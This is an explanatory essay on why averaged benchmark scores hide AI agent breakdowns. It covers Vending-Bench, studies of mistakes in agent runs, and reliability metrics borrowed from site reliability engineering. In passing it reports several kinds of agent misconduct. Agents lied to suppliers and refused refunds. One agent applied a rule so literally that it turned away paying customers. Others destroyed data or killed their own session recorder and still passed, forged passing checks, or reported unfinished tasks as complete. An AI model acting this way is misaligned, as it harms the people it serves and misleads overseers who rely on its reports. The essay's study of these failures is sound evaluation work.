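Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removes the problem of unequal run lengths by making every run cover one simulated year, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance on the last day, and the instructions tell the agent that unsold stock doesn't count. The business is also harder to run. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. But the agent has better tools for notes and reminders.

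In a run fixed at one year, an agent that never sells anything spends its $500 on fees in 250 days and goes bankrupt, so it can no longer beat a weak but active competitor by doing nothing. But a temporary stall in a profitable year doesn't have to bankrupt the agent, so the final total can still hide it.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the November results, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484.21, GPT-6 Astra at $15,514.70, and Claude Fable 5.2 in twelfth place at $9,628.48. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the older Grok 4.3 at $35. Much higher scores seem possible, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

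The public results contain less information about breakdowns than the original paper did. Andon Labs charts each model's balance over the year, but only as an average of five runs. The leaderboard gives a mean with a ± figure and has no column for the worst run or for the day sales stopped. Andon Labs notes that the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of degradation. This is decent evidence that the collapses of early 2025 have become rare among the best models, but the leaderboard doesn't give enough information to work out how rare.

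A month of inactivity in one run could go unnoticed in the average. In the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's mean was $15,514.70 ± $1,074, or a profit of about $41 a day. If it earned this evenly but did nothing for 30 days in one run, that run would end roughly $1,300 lower, including the fees it still had to pay. The mean over five runs would fall by about $260, well within the published margin.

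The averaged curves are still useful. A slide from Petersson's talk, also titled *Vending-Bench*, shows GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 late in the year (reproduced by the conference organiser AI Engineer, 2026), so a shorter test would have ranked them in the opposite order. Petersson also showed an even plainer chart, with bars for the daily income and spending of a radio station that an AI agent ran as a real business. The agent spent money almost as soon as it came in, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. A final balance near zero could have meant either that the agent was spending this way or that the station had few advertisers.

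Explanations for scores also come from the logs. Petersson said that when Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, the team at first suspected that the benchmark was broken. For Fable 5.2's twelfth place, 新智元 reports several reasons from Andon Labs. The agent recognised the test and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Its excessive caution accounted for only part of the poor result. The agent kept trading, so this was not strictly a stall, but its balance alone could equally have come from a good business that shut down in August.

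An agent can also raise its balance by treating suppliers and customers unfairly. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for, and that Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. If honest dealing is part of the task, these breakdowns increase the score.

### Winning without a sale

An agent that does nothing can still rank first when a test is short. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each ran five real online businesses. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's five lost $447 in total, compared with $1,013 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $1,282 for Gemini 4 Neon, so Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that Astra sold nothing, while Fable made 11 of the test's 12 sales. According to Andon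 Labs, Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy.

Whether this counts as a stall depends on what else Astra could have done. Holding back is sensible if each sale costs more in advertising than it brings in, as Fable's losses suggest it did. But according to Faisal, Astra also passed up useful work by reading a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including one whose job it could have done in time. An average loss of $89 could reflect prudence, a stall or both. The average also hides uneven results, because one business, Gathered Portrait, accounted for $254 of the $447.

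### What pass^k, a minimum or a variance restores

All three statistics bring back some of what averaging over runs removes. For pass^k, evaluators first need a pass mark. Suppose a Vending-Bench run passes if the agent's net worth grew. Sonnet passed three runs out of five and o3-mini four, so pass^2 is 3/10 for Sonnet and 6/10 for o3-mini, even though Sonnet has the higher mean net worth. Someone who will run the agent only once might reasonably prefer o3-mini. However, under this pass mark a gain of one dollar counts the same as a gain of thousands, and o3-mini's best run passes despite its idle stretches.

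The minimum score identifies the worst run, which is often the one most worth reading, but it depends heavily on luck and on the number of runs. If an agent collapses in one run out of ten, a set of five runs will contain no collapse 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Extra runs can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model tested fifty times will tend to look worse than an identical one tested five times. The minimum also has the same faults as the score it is taken from. Sonnet's lowest net worth is higher than GPT-4o mini's, although Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run and GPT-4o mini sold at least 65 units in every run.

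Variance can give a hint about how long breakdowns last. If $S$ is an agent's total, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

The second term is large when bad days cluster in the same run. Suppose an agent earns $25 on each working day and idles on a fifth of all days. If the idle days occur independently, its total over 100 days has a mean of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $100. If it instead idles for the whole of one run in five and works every day in the others, the mean is still $2,000 but the standard deviation is $1,000. A wide spread is therefore a reason to look for long breakdowns, but it doesn't prove they happened, because runs also differ when one agent happens to find a cheap supplier or a popular drink.

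Andon Labs also lets readers switch its leaderboard from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, which is the $K$th root of the product of the $K$ results. A single disastrous run lowers the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean. For example, four runs of 10,000 dollars and one of 100 have an ordinary mean of 8,020 and a geometric mean of about 3,980.

None of these statistics, though, shows the order of the days within a run. Suppose that A, B and C each repeat their 100 days exactly in five runs. Every run totals 2,000 dollars, so for all three agents the variance is zero, the minimum and the geometric mean are both 2,000 dollars, and pass^5 is 1 with a pass mark of 1,900 dollars. Agent B therefore scores as perfectly reliable on these measures, even though it stopped working on day 41 of every run.

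## What step-by-step labels show about failing runs

Several research groups have searched agents' logs for breakdowns on a large scale, and Rahman and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a Linux terminal (which they call computer use), averaging 33 steps; 565 on repairs to real software projects, averaging 28; and 102 on the analysis of biological data, averaging 10. The terminal and software agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

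Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence at the time and led away from a solution. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the first mistake occurred. The software and terminal runs have a label for every step, which Rahman and colleagues checked against existing collections of logs. The science runs have a label only for the first mistake.

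### Symptoms and sources

An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types in ten families. It also labeled each one as a root mistake or a cascade, meaning a mistake that followed from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, while planning mistakes made up 24.0% and reasoning mistakes 10.8%. But only 35% of the faulty actions were root mistakes, compared with 69% of the reasoning mistakes. Among first mistakes, planning and reasoning together accounted for 46% and faulty actions for 24%.

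Suppose an agent repairing the sales report wrongly decides that currency conversion is inflating the total. It calls a conversion tool that doesn't exist, tries again with different options and then edits the wrong file. Counting the errors by type gives three faulty actions and one reasoning mistake, but making the agent better at typing commands would not have made the run succeed, because the agent would still have been trying to fix the wrong problem.

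Planning is less clearly a source of trouble than reasoning, because more than half of the planning mistakes were cascades rather than root mistakes. When a second AI judge classified the same mistakes, its agreement with the first had a kappa of 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on root or cascade, but only 0.30 on the exact type. The claim that a flawed overall strategy is the most common single mistake therefore deserves little weight. Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only from the coarser labels.

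### After the first mistake

Annotators found a mistake in 1,126 runs. The agent recovered, meaning it went on to solve the task, in 343 of them and did not recover in the other 69.5%. It never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of the runs, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting the mistake or declared the task done. Rahman and colleagues call these three tendencies the failure signature, although all three occurred together in only 13.7% of the runs.

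When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. If nothing was visibly broken, they caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. These figures come from AI judges that read the agents' written reasoning, so they leave out any mistake that an agent noticed but didn't write about.

Another 588 runs, about 43% of all failures, were diffuse, meaning annotators could not identify a first mistake. The study's central conclusion, that long runs fail because agents seldom catch and reverse one early mistake, therefore applies to at most the other 57% of failures.

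### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. If an agent edits one function and breaks another, the project's tests fail and show which function broke. The agent repairs it and reruns the tests to confirm that they pass, but it may never write that its earlier edit was wrong. In their reasoning, the software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs, but many terminal tasks have no comparable test to confirm a repair.

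Noticing a mistake made little difference to recovery. In software tasks, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether they noticed or not. Both rates are higher than the overall 72%, presumably because the judges couldn't assess every run. In terminal tasks, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling the two kinds of task would wrongly make it look as if noticing reduces the chance of recovery, because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare.

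A fair test of how much a mistake matters also requires the success rate of runs without mistakes. Rahman and colleagues don't report this rate directly, so the last two rows of the table give estimates based on their published shares.

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a labelled mistake | 259 of 565 | 829 of 1,851 |
| Solved after a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved with no labelled mistake | about 76% | about 50% |
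| Solved overall | about 74% | about 36% |

A labelled mistake barely changed the agent's chances of success in software tasks, but in terminal tasks it was associated with a drop from about 50% to 19%. The first mistake therefore looks like a turning point only in terminal tasks. The estimates also show that terminal tasks were harder for these agents even when nothing identifiable went wrong, which probably explains part of the gap in recovery.

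Feedback is still a plausible explanation for the rest. Checking this would require hiding the tests from software agents or adding tests to the terminal tasks, and Rahman and colleagues did neither. They describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional.

The high recovery rate in software, 72%, also casts some doubt on the labels. A mistake is supposed to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Recovery would be impossible under a literal reading, so the annotators must have applied the condition more loosely. If they also marked minor slips that any competent agent would fix, the rate is weaker evidence that agents can recover from serious mistakes.

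### Healthy averages in failing runs

Because every step in the software and terminal runs has a label, Rahman and colleagues could measure how often one wrong step follows another. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple two-state model shows what these rates do to an average. Let $a$ be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, $b$ the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and $w$ the long-run share of wrong steps. In the long run, agents must enter the wrong state as often as they leave it, so

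$$(1-w)\,a = w\,(1-b), \qquad w=\frac{a}{a+1-b}$$

For software, $w = 0.030/(0.030+0.596) \approx 0.048$, so about 95% of steps are correct. For terminal tasks, $w = 0.053/(0.053+0.419) \approx 0.112$, so about 89% are correct. Rahman and colleagues don't report these results, which are calculated from the published rates, but their step counts agree closely, with 16,380 of 17,117 steps correct in software (95.7%) and 51,365 of 57,622 in terminal tasks (89.1%).

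A dashboard showing 89% correct steps would look reassuring, even though about 64% of the terminal runs failed. A few wrong steps can ruin a run while barely lowering the overall share of correct steps. The 829 terminal runs with a mistake averaged 7.5 wrong steps each, and the 259 software runs with a mistake averaged 2.8.

Mistakes are concentrated in fewer terminal runs than a constant-risk model predicts. If every run had the same 5.3% risk of a first mistake at each step, 26% of 25-step runs would avoid mistakes ($0.947^{25}$), and about three-quarters would contain at least one. Only 45% of the terminal runs did.

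### Whether one mistake causes the next

The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% may occur because an earlier mistake causes later ones, for example by leaving a broken file behind. But the concentration of mistakes in certain runs suggests that some tasks may also be too hard for the agent, so that it makes many mistakes in those runs and few in others.

Differences in difficulty alone can produce a jump of this size. Suppose one run in five is so hard that half its steps are wrong, only 1% of steps are wrong in the other runs, and no mistake affects the next step. Across all runs, a step would be wrong about 6% of the time after a correct step and 46% of the time after a wrong one. Anyone who looked only at these two rates would think that one mistake was leading to the next.

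The AI judges' labels suggest that some mistakes lead to later ones. The judges labeled 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as root mistakes, compared with 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last, so the share they attributed to earlier mistakes grew. But the judges only read finished logs, so they couldn't rerun the task without the first mistake to see whether the later ones would still have happened.

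In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with false ones. The more false answers there were in the history, the less accurately the model added at turn 100, even though a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. The earlier mistakes therefore caused some of the later ones. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reason at length before answering.

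Most leading agents now use reasoning models like these, so just seeing their old mistakes may do them little harm. But an agent's mistakes also change the files and databases it works on, and better reasoning doesn't restore a deleted table. The experiment didn't cover that kind of damage.

### Failed runs that end on a correct step

Rahman and colleagues report that the last step was labeled "correct" in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, though they also give 83.5% for the same measure. The share was 70.7% in software tasks and 87.6% in terminal tasks. The researchers conclude that most failing runs end as if they had succeeded.

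The labelling rules raise this figure. A step that only reads something can't count as a mistake, so an agent that ruins a program and then opens a file to check the result ends on a correct step. Runs with no labelled mistake raise the figure further, because their last step is correct by definition. These make up 50% of the failed software runs and 43% of the failed terminal runs. If the published shares refer to the same runs, then among failures with a labelled mistake, roughly 41% of the software runs and 78% of the terminal runs end on a correct step.

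Even 78% is high enough to support the advice not to judge a run by its last few lines. But a failure can be easy to see even when the last step is correct. For example, an agent might make a sensible edit, hit the step limit and leave a program that crashes on startup.

### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched all their runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. Their main AI judge confirmed 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

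Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, which destroyed weeks of computation, and still passed. Another killed the process recording its own session and also passed.

Step labels did not reliably catch such damage, as 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps that annotators had labelled correct. A step counted as a mistake only if it led away from the goal, and deleting the experiment did not lead away from building the project. It may even have been the quickest way to finish it. Evaluators who care about side effects therefore have to look for them separately, even if they already label every step.

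The two AI judges gave different estimates of how common such damage is. Out of roughly 1,150 solved runs, one judge found 3 with an irreversible, destructive action and the other found 14. At those rates, an agent would take such an action about 3 to 12 times in every thousand tasks it completes. The real number could be higher. Rahman and colleagues write that a keyword search supplied the candidates for the judges to review, but they also report that a keyword search alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions. They don't explain how both can be true.

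In some of the logged runs, agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This was most common in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic test would expose it.

### HORIZON and the role of task length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues present HORIZON, a benchmark that makes the same kinds of task progressively longer and tracks what changes. They define a task's length as the number of actions the best possible agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions, however many a real agent takes. They lengthen tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together.

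Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which was shorter for websites and robots than for databases and operating systems. An agent with a steady 90% chance of getting each step right would complete 59% of five-step tasks and 12% of twenty-step tasks, so the fall doesn't show that agents behave worse as they go on.

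An AI judge also assigned the failures to seven categories. It attributed 72.5% to problems that arose during the run, such as poor planning, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes, and the other 27.5% to the agent's design (memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions). Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks.

The finding about planning fits the map by Rahman and colleagues well, and it is more convincing because the two studies used different tasks and categories. They seem to disagree sharply about memory, which accounts for only 1.2% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, but much of the gap probably comes from the categories. HORIZON counts ignoring an instruction still visible in the agent's history as forgetting, while Rahman and colleagues count ignored constraints as planning mistakes. HORIZON also assigns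 causes to whole runs rather than single mistakes. Even in HORIZON, memory problems account for at most 27.5% of failures overall, so they could dominate only in the longest tasks, if at all.

HORIZON's categories also rest on less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Two experts labelled 40 of the failed runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. The AI judge that then classified the rest was checked against only one human annotator, also on 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.84.

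### Repairs inside runs that fail anyway

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) records whether agents fixed their mistakes along the way, which HORIZON doesn't, and provides some evidence against the idea that agents seldom recover. Qi, Yin and colleagues marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. In each run they identified one critical error, the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. Of the remaining 331 errors, the agents repaired 205, or 62%. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 remained but did no harm.

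All 50 runs failed, so a recovery rate based on final outcomes would be zero, despite the 205 repairs. Agents may be reasonably good at fixing ordinary mistakes and still fail because of one they don't fix. If so, developers might gain less from improving error correction in general than from finding out what distinguishes the critical errors.

Qi and colleagues also point out that the first error in a run may not be the critical one. In another 486 failed runs, the critical error often came in the middle or later, after the agent had spent many steps gathering information. In the failed terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the first mistake came early, at a median of about step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. In their software runs, the medians were about step 14 and 23 steps. The idea that one early mistake decides a run therefore fits terminal tasks better than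 software tasks.

Finding the critical error gets harder as runs get longer. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on software runs, which averaged 120.

### What happens when agents learn of their mistakes

It is hard to judge from finished logs whether noticing a mistake helps, because the mistakes agents notice may differ from the ones they miss. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, including agents built on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They then restored the computer to its state at the mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and had the same agent continue from there.

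Without help, GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Both rates are close to the 19% for terminal tasks, although the tests differ. Hu and colleagues used only runs that the agent had already failed, so their test excludes mistakes the agent had fixed on its own the first time.

For the three strongest models combined, the recovery rate was 18% without a hint, 24% when the agents were told that something had gone wrong, and 37% when they were also told where. Most attempts still failed even with the location. This agrees with the finding that noticing a mistake isn't enough, and it is better evidence because the agents started from identical states.

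The desktop agents noticed far fewer of their mistakes than the terminal agents did. Depending on the model, they noticed something wrong in 20% to 38% of the restored states. This is probably because a terminal prints an error message when a command fails, while a wrong figure in a desktop document looks like a right one. The mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step.

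Recovery also depended on how many steps after the mistake an agent resumed. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and none recovered without help when it resumed 25 steps after the mistake. However, 83% of the restored states came from three weaker models that seldom recovered at any distance, so the result is less informative about the strongest agents.

### Flaws that successful runs share

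A list of what went wrong in failed runs can mislead if nobody checks whether the same things happened in successful ones. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful runs among 310 from ITBench, where agents diagnose faults in computer systems. Repeated steps, which many taxonomies count as a failure, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs by one model, Kimi-K2. Checking repeatedly is often the only way for an agent to see whether a service is stabilising.

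A better warning sign was accepting a diagnosis without properly checking it. Sebin and colleagues call this "incorrect verification" and describe it as the strongest predictor of failure. It was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. But they list it as fatal in one place and recoverable in another, so it is best read as a risk factor. The number of problem types per failed run ranged from 2.6 for Gemini-3-Flash to 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Making the agent confirm its diagnosis with an outside check might therefore rescue many of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs but fewer of GPT-OSS-120B's, which typically had several other faults.

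Models with similar scores can run very different numbers of web searches. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 search tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 54.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 53.9, but V3.2 averaged 14 searches per task and V4-Flash averaged 22. Someone who pays for each search might care more about that difference than about the half-point difference in score.

Liu and colleagues also had AI judges flag 6,545 "failure nodes". A flag can mark a sound step, such as opening a page whose contents show that the final answer is wrong, so this total is not a count of mistakes. When they audited some of the runs for mistaken decisions, they found none, although the original procedure had produced 349 flags in those runs. Flags, types of problem and wrong steps are different things, so totals from studies that count different ones can't be compared.

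Even a well-tested diagnosis may not apply to the next model. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed a long computer-security task because it never obtained a piece of information it needed later. A short hint made it much more likely to find the information, and it then usually finished the task. The same hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find it. Without useful guidance, the newer model nearly always found the information but often failed later.

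## What site reliability engineering measures instead of averages

Annotators can label the steps of a few thousand finished runs, but a company with agents at work all day can't have people read every log. Engineers who run large online services can't inspect millions of requests one by one either. Their practice, site reliability engineering (SRE), includes several ways to summarize how a service performed without hiding its worst hours. The same calculations are easy to apply to agents, but SRE relies on a quick way to tell good events from bad ones, and for agents there often isn't one.

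### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

A service level indicator is a precisely defined measure of one aspect of a service's quality, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is a target for that measure, such as 99.9% over 30 days. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, advises against a target of 100%, because it can slow new releases and lead to expensive, overcautious designs. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. A service that gets a million requests a month can fail 1,000 of them and still meet a 99.9% objective. Its engineers can use what remains of the budget to decide whether to risk a new release.

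Engineers can also state the budget as time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. A service could use all of it in one outage or in 720 outages of 3.6 seconds, one every hour, and its monthly availability would be 99.9% either way. The single outage would stop everyone's work for most of an hour, while most users would barely notice the short ones because their software would retry.

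### Percentiles instead of means

Suppose one service answers every request in 0.2 seconds, and another answers 95 of every 100 requests in 0.1 seconds and the other five in 2.1 seconds. Both have a mean response time of 0.2 seconds. The median is even more misleading, since it makes the second service look twice as fast. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests get an answer, is 0.2 seconds for the first service and 2.1 seconds for the second.

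Sloss, Nukala and Rau (2018), in *Metrics That Matter*, explain that Google's reliability engineers originally set targets for the median but found that users could be unhappy even when a service beat its target. Google's research then showed that delays as small as 200 milliseconds made people search significantly less, so the engineers began to measure the 95th and 99th percentiles.

Sloss and colleagues also show how an availability figure can hide delays. Suppose one request in 30 gets stuck, and the user's phone app retries successfully after ten seconds. If engineers count only errors, the service is 100% available, but users accustomed to half-second responses would call it 97% available. Counting slow responses as failures fixes this. An agent's pass rate hides stalls in the same way if it has no time limit.

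Percentiles don't show when the slow responses happened, though. If 5% of a month's requests are slow, they could be spread evenly over the month or all fall within a day and a half.

### Google's windowed user-uptime

Many companies measure availability by the success ratio, which is the share of requests that succeed. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two faults in this measure, found in Google's office applications, such as Gmail and Drive. In one case, the most active 1% of users made 62% of the requests, so the ratio mostly reflected their experience. Also, during an outage, some people and programs give up, which makes the outage look smaller, while others retry constantly, which makes it look larger.

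An alternative, windowed user-uptime, puts each user's requests in time order. The time between two consecutive requests counts as uptime if the first succeeded and as downtime if it failed. If the gap is longer than a cutoff, the user was probably away, so it doesn't count as either. For Gmail the cutoff is 30 minutes, because 99% of gaps are shorter than that.

For example, suppose a user's requests succeed at 9:00, fail at 9:10, 9:11, 9:12 and 9:13, succeed at 9:20 and 9:30, and then stop until 11:00. The user has 20 minutes of uptime and 10 of downtime, or 67% availability. The success ratio up to 9:30 is lower, at three out of seven, or 43%, because the user kept retrying. Google calculates availability for the whole service by dividing all users' total uptime by their total uptime and downtime.

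The second part of the method deals with timing. For every window length $w$, from one minute to the whole month, a program slides a window of that length along the record and keeps the lowest availability it finds:

$$\text{MCR}(w)=\min_{t_2-t_1=w} A(t_1,t_2)$$

$A(t_1,t_2)$ is the availability between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and MCR stands for "minimal cumulative ratio". The table applies the formula to the two ways of distributing 43.2 minutes of downtime, assuming that users are equally active throughout the month.

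| Length of window | Worst window with one 43.2-minute outage | Worst window with 3.6 seconds down every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Hauer and colleagues found the same kind of difference between Google Drive and the chat service Hangouts. Both had 99.972% availability over one month (Google rescaled the published figures to keep the real ones private). The worst windows showed that a single episode of about four hours had kept Hangouts' availability from being higher. Drive had many short episodes, which would continue month after month unless engineers fixed the cause. The two services needed different responses, but the monthly ratio didn't show this.

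Comparing user-uptime with the success ratio can also reveal a new fault. During a long Drive problem, the two measures moved together until day 18 and then diverged. Engineers discovered that their attempted fix for the first fault had introduced a second one, which changed how users' software behaved. On either graph alone, the two faults looked like one continuous incident.

Google needed about a year to introduce the measure across its office applications, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to count and whether users could notice their failure. If the measure is adapted to agents, the definitions will probably take longer than the calculations there as well.

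### Time between failures and time to recovery

An older way to keep frequency and duration apart is to report two averages. The mean time between failures runs from the start of one failure to the start of the next, and the mean time to recovery is how long a failure lasts. If the mean time to failure, $\text{MTTF}$, covers only the working stretch, then

$$\text{availability}=\frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

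where $\text{MTTR}$ is the mean time to recovery and the denominator is the mean time between failures. The service with one outage fails every 30 days and takes 43.2 minutes to recover. The other fails every hour and takes 3.6 seconds. The fraction is the same, but the two averages tell the services apart immediately.

These are still averages, and a few long outages can dominate them. If nine recoveries take 10 minutes and a tenth takes 10 hours, the mean is 69 minutes, which is far from any of the actual recovery times. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends.

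Both averages also depend on what counts as a failure. Hauer and colleagues note that under Google's contract for its office applications, a service counted as down when more than 5% of user requests failed. An error rate of 5.1% was therefore treated the same as one of 99%, while a rate of 4.9% didn't count as downtime.

### Burn-rate alerts

A monthly figure arrives too late to stop an outage, so engineers watch how fast a service is using up its error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines the burn rate as this speed relative to the objective. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. A service that spends 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour has a burn rate of

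$$\frac{0.02}{1/720}=14.4$$

because an hour is 1/720 of 30 days. With a 99.9% objective, this means that 1.44% of requests are failing. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and would exhaust the budget in about 43 minutes, but it would spend the first 2% in only 52 seconds.

Google suggests paging an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. The short window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does. Further alerts catch slower losses, such as 5% of the budget in six hours or 10% in three days. The three-day alert can wait for the next working day.

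A simple rule that sends an alert whenever errors have lasted ten minutes would miss a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, even though each of those outages uses almost 12% of the month's error budget. A similar rule could miss an agent that stalls, does a little work and stalls again.

### Heartbeats that show completed work

A heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is running, can continue long after the program has stopped doing its job. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) studied 100 failures in which a program kept running but lost some of its functions. In 48 of them, a function was stuck while the program could still answer its heartbeat checks on time. In another 15, the program silently lost data or produced wrong results. The sample came from bug reports that developers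 had marked as critical, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

In a slide presentation of the study, Lou and colleagues describe an incident in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The program passed a health check and could still read data, but writes had been timing out for more than ten minutes.

Lou and colleagues built a tool that generates better checks from a program's own code. Each check regularly runs a small version of a risky operation, such as writing one record, so it tends to get stuck when the real operation does. These checks detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, in a median of 4.2 seconds, while the best hand-written checks detected 11.

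There is a simpler method for background jobs. AWS's *Monitor operational metrics of data processing jobs* recommends an alert when too much time has passed since the last completed run, and another when a job produces no result. These alerts suit agents better than a heartbeat that only shows the process is running, because an agent stuck in a loop is still running. The o3-mini agent that got stuck writing about the next day in Vending-Bench would have sent a steady heartbeat throughout. A useful heartbeat would be sent only after a result that someone can check, such as a passing test or a delivered order.

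### When every call succeeds and the task isn't done

A web server usually returns an error code when a request fails, but an agent can send a valid request for the wrong thing and get a success code. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested how often ordinary monitoring misses this. Agents built on seven models had 30 seconds to copy a file to another site of a real data service, or to delete one from every site. A separate program checked the stored files every three seconds to see whether the agent had met the deadline.

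In 56 copying trials without an artificial fault, the agents missed the deadline 23 times. They reported success in 21 of those cases, and monitoring based on error codes and service health passed 14. Some agents had given the destination's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and stayed healthy, but no file arrived. In another 56 trials, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive in time. Monitoring passed 47 of them.

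An AI judge that read the log but not the stored files passed none of the 23 failures, but it passed only 13 of the 33 successes. Telling agents the exact target and deadline reduced the failures from 23 to 8, although the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

Orzechowski and colleagues then used the checking program to determine when a task was finished. If a check failed, the system called the agent again or waited and rechecked. Of 112 copying trials, 109 ended in confirmed success, and the system reported the other three as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109. For the two models with billing data, this method raised model costs by 5% to 17%.

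The record also included every missed deadline, even if the agent later succeeded. With the artificial delay, none of the first attempts finished on time, but 53 of 56 trials eventually succeeded. An ordinary benchmark score would show only the final pass rate of 95%.

This is the best evidence so far that service level objectives can work for agents, but the tasks were unusually easy to check. The program compared the number of bytes at the destination with the expected number and didn't examine the contents. The study also defined success by the program's result, so the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes in that definition. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that such results could be used in an error budget, though they didn't build one.

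### Choosing what to count

An agent's steps depend on one another, so they are a poor substitute for requests. The terminal runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues would have comfortably met an objective of 85% correct steps, even though most of the runs failed.

Monitoring each job in a data pipeline separately can miss a failure of the whole pipeline. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* describes a job that adds a field to the data for a later job to use. The later job doesn't expect the field and drops it, so the user never sees the data, even though monitoring of each job shows no fault. The chapter therefore recommends setting objectives for the whole pipeline, such as completing successfully within a given time.

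If only whole runs count, a twelve-hour run produces a single event, at the end. Checkable milestones, each with its own deadline, are a reasonable compromise. For the sales report, one milestone might be a written explanation of the wrong total within an hour, and another might be a script that gives the right total within two hours. This works only if the task has natural stages that someone can define in advance.

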